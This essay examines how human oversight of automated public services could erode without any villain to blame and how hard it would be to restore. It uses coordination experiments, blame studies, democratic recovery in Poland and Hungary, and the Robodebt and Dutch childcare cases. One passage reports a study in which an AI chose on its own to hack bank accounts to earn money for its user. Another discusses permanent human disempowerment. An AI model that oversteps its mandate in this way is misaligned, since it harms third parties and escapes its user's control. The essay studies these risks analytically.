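Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers keep within limits when it is in their interest, usually because they expect citizens to resist together if they don't. But citizens will resist together only if they agree on what counts as a violation and expect one another to act.

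Suppose the city has two groups, renters and homeowners, and losing human review would cost each person $600. Protesting costs each person $200 in time and trouble, and the council gives way only if both groups protest. The table shows what each renter loses, and homeowners face the same choice.

| | Homeowners protest | Homeowners stay home |
|---|---|---|
| **Renters protest** | $200 | $800 |
| **Renters stay home** | $600 | $600 |

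If the renters think the homeowners will protest with probability *q*, each renter expects to lose 800 − 600*q* dollars by protesting and $600 by staying home. They should protest only if *q* is above one in three, the $200 cost of protesting divided by the $600 cost of losing review.

If the council abolished review by public decree, each group could be fairly sure that the other saw a violation. Both would protest, and a council that foresaw this would not issue the decree. Leaving one post empty is much more ambiguous. Suppose both groups privately consider it serious, but the renters see only a 60 percent chance that the homeowners agree, and only a 50 percent chance that homeowners who agree would trust the renters to turn out. That makes *q* 30 percent, so the renters stay home. The homeowners reason the same way, and everyone loses $600 instead of $200. An observer might conclude that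 faster payments had bought their silence, although the payments played no part.

A single leader also lets people combine their complaints. A voter who dislikes six things a president has done can punish all six with one vote. If six agencies and companies each remove one safeguard, no single vote can punish them all. Each loss alone may also not be worth the effort of a protest, as when one leader removes safeguards one at a time. Opponents could get around this by demanding one law that covers all six, then blaming the legislators who vote against it.

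A clear law would also help people agree on what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that if ordinary people share a standard for what deserves punishment, they can enforce rules themselves, for instance by refusing to cooperate with rule-breakers. A law might require every benefits office to employ someone who can reverse a decision within thirty days. Everyone would recognise an empty post as a violation, though they might still fail to notice a reviewer who approves whatever the machine decides.

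Officials face a coordination problem too. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known legal limits help administrators predict whether their colleagues will also refuse to violate people's rights. That protection disappears if AI replaces the administrators, unless developers build systems that refuse unlawful orders.

### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had more than 500 students play a version of Weingast's game for money. In each group of three, a leader could take from both other players, or take from one and give the other a share. Each player the leader took from lost 6 units, but the leader received only 3 of them. If the leader took from only one player, 1 of those 3 units went to the other. The attempt failed only if both players paid to resist it.

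Leaders who took from both players in the first ten rounds met successful joint resistance 69 percent of the time. They soon learned to divide the players, targeting only one in more than 95 percent of later attempts. When groups changed every round and players couldn't communicate, leaders took from someone in 92.5 percent of the later rounds. The rate fell to about 75 percent when the two players could signal whether they intended to resist, and below 45 percent when they could also stay in the same group throughout.

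Automation could divide people in a similar way without anyone planning it. Most claimants gain from faster payments, while a few with unusual circumstances lose their only chance of a fair hearing. The majority have no more reason to protest than the beneficiaries in the experiment did.

On the other hand, nobody would be choosing victims or punishing objectors. In the experiment, when a beneficiary resisted, the leader often retaliated by making that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid which player had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. People who oppose a diffuse loss of oversight may similarly have less to fear. Unlike residents of the invented city, though, these players could still see that a leader had taken something, and from whom.

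In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when players could talk openly instead of sending restricted messages. Local newspapers, unions and claimants' groups could give residents some of the same opportunity to learn that others are worried too.

### Opposition without a villain

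People who oppose a leader's attempt to gain more power usually have a date to organise around. Turks who objected to Erdoğan's plans for the Constitutional Court could campaign before the 2010 referendum, even though they lost. Opponents of automation have no such date, and each decision-maker they approach can truthfully say that their own decision changed very little.

Once people do object, however, the lack of a leader may help them. Few partisans in Graham and Svolik's experiment would cross party lines to punish undemocratic conduct, but people can oppose a loss of oversight without doing so if neither party has caused or defended it.

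A leader who is amassing power can also claim credit for the benefits, as Poland's Law and Justice party did with its child payments. If AI's benefits came from dozens of companies under successive governments, no politician could easily ask voters to overlook the loss of oversight in return. The Mexican programmes that every major party supported brought the governing party no detectable gain in votes.

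The absence of a leader could also make AI more attractive. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel reason that people in a polarized country will prefer their own party to AI, but will be more willing to let AI decide when the other party is in power, because they expect AI to be less partisan. If so, each change of government would give a different half of the country a reason to welcome automation, even without loyalty to a leader or gratitude for any benefit.

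Party loyalty mainly affects whether people excuse a violation they know about, but when no single leader is responsible, they may not recognise the violation at all. Opposition to lost oversight is therefore likely to start later than opposition to a leader who amasses power, and it would probably need some event that made the loss obvious. Once it starts, it could spread more easily across parties.

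### Who gets the blame when a machine is wrong

A harmful decision could be such an event if people blamed those who had automated it. Legal scholars have worried that officials will escape blame by pointing to the algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison.

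Having an algorithm's advice didn't protect the judge from blame. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents blamed a judge who followed the advice about 9 points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who overruled it about 6 points more. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce their blame of the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement blamed the judge more, which suggests that officials can be blamed for seeming to let a machine do their job.

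Blame had little political consequence, though. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether respondents in the first study would vote for the judge.

In a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) also found that people held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. But they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Governments buy most of their algorithms from private companies, so they usually use the arrangement that attracts less blame.

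Other researchers have found that automation protects those in charge from blame. In a survey experiment by Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or helped make the decision. A review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describes research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at discrimination by humans, and were less inclined to blame the organisation. The conflict with the American and Dutch results could be due to differences between the countries or between the decisions respondents read about.

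In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured blame through changes in pay. They gave 149 participants at a German university a set of puzzles, then let them rely on their own answers or delegate. Half could delegate to another participant and half to an equally accurate algorithm. A wrong answer cost a third person money, and that person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay.

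After a failure, people added an average of €1.30 to the pay of someone who had delegated to the algorithm, compared with €0.85 for someone who had relied on their own answers. Delegating to a human made no significant difference. The benefit of delegating to the algorithm was small and only just statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether it was larger than the benefit of delegating to a human.

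How much an AI decides seems to affect blame more than whether someone used an AI at all. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people in Britain and the United States judge a case in which an AI system made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

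In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of one. The user was a private person, so the result may not carry over to officials, whom people expect to supervise what their offices do. But it suggests that a mayor who told an AI system to shorten the waiting list and let it choose how would get less blame for what it did than a mayor who chose the method.

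The experiments suggest that people still blame officials who visibly make the final decision, at least in the United States. Officials are more likely to escape some of the blame when an outside company built the system or when the system acts with little direction. Both conditions become more common as governments automate more of their work, so the American experiment's finding about the judge may apply better to today's governments than to heavily automated ones.

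A person can also be easy to blame without being responsible. Feier and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", in which a person working with a machine takes the blame for failures outside their control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a city dismissed one reviewer after every scandal, residents would have someone to blame each time but would gain no control over the system.

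An American lawsuit shows how people can dispute where a decision was made. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a 2023 case in which families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm was usually wrong but counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the algorithm was only a clinical guide. The families found someone to sue, but only after they knew that they had been harmed and that an algorithm might have contributed.

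In all of these experiments, by contrast, the researchers told participants what had gone wrong. They also asked about blame for a bad decision, not blame for removing the people who could have corrected it. A wrongly rejected claimant might blame the council and never learn that a caseworker used to be able to reverse such decisions.

### Companies with famous chiefs

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are household names in the United States, so the AI industry isn't anonymous, though AI's effects may be diffuse. *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 63 percent of 1,000 adults surveyed in May agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, not ordinary Americans. Opponents have also been good at finding local targets, such as data centres and politicians the industry backs.

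These targets could solve part of the coordination problem, because people who disagree about which AI systems are dangerous can still agree that they distrust the companies. But voters can't remove a chief executive. In the same survey, 78 percent felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. Even a board may struggle to remove a chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

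Replacing him might not have restored much oversight. A new chief executive would face the same competitors, and the offices that had stopped training reviewers would still have none. Anger at a famous person is most useful to opponents if it helps them pass a law covering every company, as anger at one railway owner might once have helped regulate all railways.

### When someone takes control of the benefits

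A single leader or company could still try to expand its power. A president might move every benefit payment onto one AI system that the presidency controls, or a company that supplied most cities might threaten to withdraw from any city that regulated it. People would then know whom to blame, and they would find it much easier to agree on what counts as a violation.

But the leader would gain ways to divide them. Suppose the president takes $600 from each renter in the example and gives each homeowner $100. Everyone can see what happened and who did it. Protesting would still cost a homeowner $200, and success would only take away her $100. She therefore stays home, and the renters know they would be protesting alone. The president could also claim credit for the $100, rely on loyal party voters, and make future payments conditional on obedience.

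Homeowners do have a reason to help, because they could be next. Weingast showed that groups who face the same ruler repeatedly can protect each other if they share an understanding that each will resist any attack on the other, and that a group that fails to do so once can expect no help later. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also take advantage of repeated encounters, by punishing whichever beneficiary resists. In their experiment, when players met repeatedly but couldn't communicate, leaders still took from someone in 67 to 88 percent of the later rounds.

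Communication helped the players partly because leaders couldn't see it. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have good reason to make people's conversations observable, and cite a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names. A government that could read what people told their personal AI agents would learn far more, including which homeowners were thinking of joining the renters.

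A company would find some of this harder because it has no party whose voters would excuse its conduct, and politicians who might tolerate an ally's abuses have less reason to tolerate a supplier that threatens them. The greater danger is probably a company and a government that need each other, with the company providing the AI system and the government providing loyal voters.

People might lose oversight gradually, with nobody to blame, and only later face a leader who tries to amass power. They would then know whom to resist, but the officials who could once have refused orders would be gone. In the invented city, a mayor who wanted to stop a critic's housing payments would need only someone willing to change the system's settings.

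## Whether lost oversight could be recovered

Suppose a newspaper reveals that the mayor stopped a critic's payments, and residents decide they want caseworkers again. To get them back, people have to notice the harm, someone has to know how to do the work or at least judge it, and an institution needs the power to order the change. These residents have noticed the harm and can still elect a council that will hire caseworkers, but they may not find anyone who remembers how to assess a claim. People who live under an aggrandizer tend to have the opposite problem. Many dismissed judges and journalists could still do their old jobs, but the leader controls the institutions that could reappoint them.

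### How often democracies recover

Researchers at V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that scores countries' democracy from 0 to 1 each year, use "U-turn" for a decline that soon leads to a recovery. The score has to fall by at least 0.1 and then rise by at least 0.1, with the rise starting no more than five years after the fall ends. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counted 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022. These made up 48 percent of all completed declines, and about 70 percent of those completed since the mid-1990s. In 93 percent of the U-turns, the country ended up roughly as democratic as before, or more so.

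These figures make recovery look easier than it is. They count only completed declines, so they leave out another 40 that were still under way in 2022. If a leader weakens institutions for twenty years, the decline isn't counted until he stops. Many of the countries were also never democracies. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that 36 of 68 U-turns that restored a country's earlier score began and ended under undemocratic governments. *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (Nord and Lindberg, 2025) looked only at declines that began in democracies, and found that democracy broke down in about 80 percent of them. Since 1994, it has returned after 54 percent of breakdowns.

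Few recent democratic recoveries have lasted. Bianchi and colleagues identified 21 countries that returned to democracy after 1994, and only two of them, Mali and Malawi, stayed at that level for five years. Both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Before 1994, more than four-fifths of recoveries had lasted five years. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) count of 25 countries where democracy had eroded, only Sri Lanka had sustained a recovery for more than five years. Three other recoveries, including Poland's, were too recent to judge, and six countries had begun to recover and then started to slide again.

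Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on loyalists whom the old leader left in important posts, and partly on new leaders who find the powers they inherit too useful to give up. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning for the rule of law, and his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. A new council in the invented city would face a similar temptation. It would inherit a benefits system that carries out every instruction, and it might be slow to hire people who can refuse instructions.

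According to Nord and Lindberg, leaders who lose power before destroying democracy have typically made a bad mistake, such as mismanaging the economy or letting corruption reach the top. If AI kept incomes growing and petty corruption low, voters would have fewer such mistakes to punish and might keep a government they would otherwise have removed.

### Poland and Hungary

In Poland, Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, after eight years in power. The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, tried to free the public media from party control, but the Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled with its own judges, obstructed him. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, also obstructed bills that Tusk's coalition passed to overhaul the Tribunal. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, also won with the party's support, and Tusk lacks the three-fifths majority needed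 to override a veto. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) shows a large improvement in Poland since 2022, but the country's 2025 score was still below its 2015 level.

Viktor Orbán had sixteen years to change Hungary, twice as long as Law and Justice had in Poland. His party put loyalists in charge of the courts, the prosecution service and the media regulator, many for terms of nine or twelve years. On April 12, 2026, about 79 percent of voters turned out, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) reports that Tisza could amend the constitution because it had more than two-thirds of parliament, and that by the end of July it had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court. Tisza also voted to abolish an office that investigated journalists and civic groups. The European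 Union has since released €4.2 billion in frozen funds.

Some supporters of the change are uneasy because Orbán used the same kind of majority to build his system. Tisza also limited members of parliament to twelve years' service, counting past terms, which affects the old governing party most. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the dismissals dangerous but necessary. In July, the European Commission saw progress but asked for further court reforms and stricter anti-corruption rules, according to Pester Lloyd's *EU fordert weitere Rechtsstaatsreformen in Ungarn* (2026).

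Global Rift suggests judging Hungary's recovery partly by whether courts can rule against the new government. They have done so at least once. Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) reports that in early December the Constitutional Court struck down a law on state assets at the new president's request and sent it back to parliament. One ruling is a good sign, but nobody will know whether the recovery has lasted until Tisza has fought an election it might lose.

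Orbán won four elections in a row before this, so people who tolerate a loss for many years may not have accepted it for good. Hungarians could still act because Orbán had tilted elections without abolishing them, and some people still knew how an independent court or newspaper works. Magyar had spent two decades in and around Orbán's party and knew how it had built the system. If an AI system replaced officials over sixteen years, there might be no insider like him left.

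### Two automated systems that governments withdrew

Governments have already had to undo automation that went wrong. In 2015, Australia began testing a system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, so anyone with irregular work could look like a cheat. Staff used to check such mismatches themselves, about 20,000 a year. From 2016, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing.

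Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it removed the same kind of reviewer that the invented city lost. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Many of them complained publicly within months, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of an administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, so the question never reached a court that could have settled it for every case. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, more than four years after the first tests, when Deanna Amato, helped by Victoria Legal Aid, was about to win a case in the Federal Court.

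The Dutch tax authority made parents repay childcare benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors or mere suspicion of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to flag risky applications, and the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the flagged applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that nobody told them why the model had flagged each one, so they had little basis for overruling it.

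An internal legal adviser and the national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, but the highest administrative court kept upholding the full repayments until October 2019. Years of work by a parents' lawyer, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament finally forced a change. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, nearly eight years after the model came into use. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

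In both countries the victims noticed the harm long before anyone with power acted on it. Returning to human checks was also fairly easy in practice, because both agencies still employed people who knew how to check a file. Neither system gave its victims anything in return. In the invented city, by contrast, a few wrongly rejected claimants would be complaining about a service their neighbours like, and would find it harder to interest a lawyer, a journalist or a member of parliament.

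### Whether anyone could still do the work

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it in some examinations but not in others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

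It is unclear how much of the six-percentage-point fall came from lost skill, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to acquire. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. In most trials AI raises that share, so something other than skill, such as workload or a healthier group of patients, probably changed as well.

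The evidence that AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place is stronger, because it comes from randomized experiments. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students and gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while those who couldn't scored 67 percent.

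These results involve small skills and short periods, and a benefits office could train its staff better than a chatbot trains a teenager. But they suggest that the greater danger lies with staff who join after the machine takes over. A caseworker with twenty years of practice may need only a few weeks to recover her skills, but the newer staff will never have learned them, and once the last experienced caseworker has died or moved away, nobody will be left to teach them.

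People can sometimes rebuild a lost skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an accounting company that gave up the software that handled its clients' fixed assets. Its accountants found they no longer knew how to do parts of the work and had to find ways to relearn them. They could do so because accounting rules exist on paper and other firms still did the calculations by hand. A city could similarly draw on a neighbouring city's caseworkers, unless every city had bought the same system.

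### When people notice too late

A simple model can combine the political and the technical side. Suppose people restore human review once the harm they recognise exceeds the cost of going back:

*sH > C(1 + g)ᵗ*

Here *H* is the harm that restoring review would prevent, and *s* is the share of it that people recognise. *C* is the cost of restoring review on the day the last caseworker leaves. That cost grows at an annual rate *g* as people forget the work and other services come to rely on the system, and *t* is the number of years since then. The political scientist Carolina Plescia makes the same point about democracies in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, urging early action because damaged institutions make a decline much harder to reverse.

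In the invented city, the harm is $2 million and the initial cost is $400,000. The cost rises by 30 percent a year, and residents recognise another tenth of the harm each year.

| Years since the last caseworker left | Actual harm | Harm people recognise | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |
| **4** | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $1.1 million |
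| **6** | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.9 million |
| **8** | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $3.3 million |
| **10** | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $5.5 million |

For the first six years, the city would gain by going back, but residents see too little of the harm to try. In the tenth year they see all of it, but by then they would be right to leave things as they are. If they had seen all of the harm at any time in the first six years, they would have chosen to go back. A pollster in the tenth year would find well-informed residents choosing to keep the machine, and might wrongly conclude that the benefits had won them over.

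A scandal that revealed the full harm in year five would bring the caseworkers back, since $2 million is more than the $1.5 million it would cost. The same scandal in year eight would not bring them back. The city could also make their return more likely by acting in advance. If a yearly audit doubled the speed at which residents recognised the harm, residents would return to caseworkers in year two. If the city kept a few people in practice as caseworkers, so that the cost of bringing caseworkers back rose by only 10 percent a year, residents would return to them in year three.

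In the model, abundance makes human oversight harder to restore, because people may have to accept slower decisions and smaller payments to get it back. This can deter them even if they never agreed to give up oversight in return for the benefits.

The model treats the city as a single person who weighs everything at once, but in Robodebt the harm and the benefits fell to different people. Welfare recipients knew about the harm years before the system stopped, but ministers had already counted on more than a billion dollars in savings. Such a system stops only if the harm outweighs the benefits for whoever has the power to stop it, or if someone else forces them to.

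### Why AI might be easier or harder to undo

A city can change its software without voting anyone out. Orbán had reason to make his own removal difficult. A benefits system has no such motive, but the people around it may have reasons to keep it. Officials who bought it will not want to admit a mistake, and a supplier that would lose the contract can lobby the council and warn that a change would cause chaos.

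A city that distrusts one supplier can also switch to another, a choice citizens don't have with a constitutional court. Switching would let the city escape a bad product or an abusive company, but it would not restore human oversight if the new system were just as hard to overrule. Sometimes the city could return to an earlier version of the same software, but it can rely on this only if it holds a copy. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older model GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

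The most promising difference is that AI could help people check AI. A second system could reread the city's 4,000 files overnight and pick the fifty strangest decisions for a person to examine. In the model, this would raise the share of harm that people recognise, possibly years before a journalist found a victim. AI tutors that give hints instead of answers might also train new caseworkers faster than the old ones learned. Both ideas depend on keeping at least a few people who can tell whether the second system is right, since two systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

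Competition discourages countries from restoring oversight. Hungary gained €4.2 billion by restoring its courts, because the European Union had made the money conditional on it. A country that restored human review of AI while its rivals did without it would more likely be at a disadvantage. A treaty or trading bloc could reward countries for restoring review, as the EU rewarded Hungary, but only if its members had kept enough oversight themselves to want to.

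People may also have nothing to compare the system with. Hungarians over forty could remember an independent constitutional court, and Poles had lost theirs only eight years earlier. Over time, residents who have never met a caseworker will not miss one, and the city will have no recent record of how often caseworkers caught mistakes. The city could create one by having people decide a random sample of claims each year. This would also keep them in practice, so one small expense would help with two of the three things recovery needs.

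*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory and realistic mechanisms for restoring it". People could still be healthy, numerous and rich after such a loss. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over decisions is not enough to meet the definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Failing to recover influence by some date is not enough either. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way to reverse it remains.

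By this standard, the invented city is far from permanent disempowerment, even in the tenth year. It could still pay $5.5 million and hire caseworkers from elsewhere, and a richer city might do so on principle. The definition would begin to apply if no other city had caseworkers either, the council could no longer direct the system, and the people who could direct it did not need the residents. If they then stopped the payments, residents would recognise the harm within a month but could do nothing about it.

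Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a possibility to investigate, not a forecast. It is difficult to prevent because a reversible loss of oversight may look the same from outside as an irreversible one for a long time. In both cases the payments arrive, elections take place and few people complain. A council could find out which it has by occasionally switching the system off for a planned week and seeing whether its staff can still decide claims.
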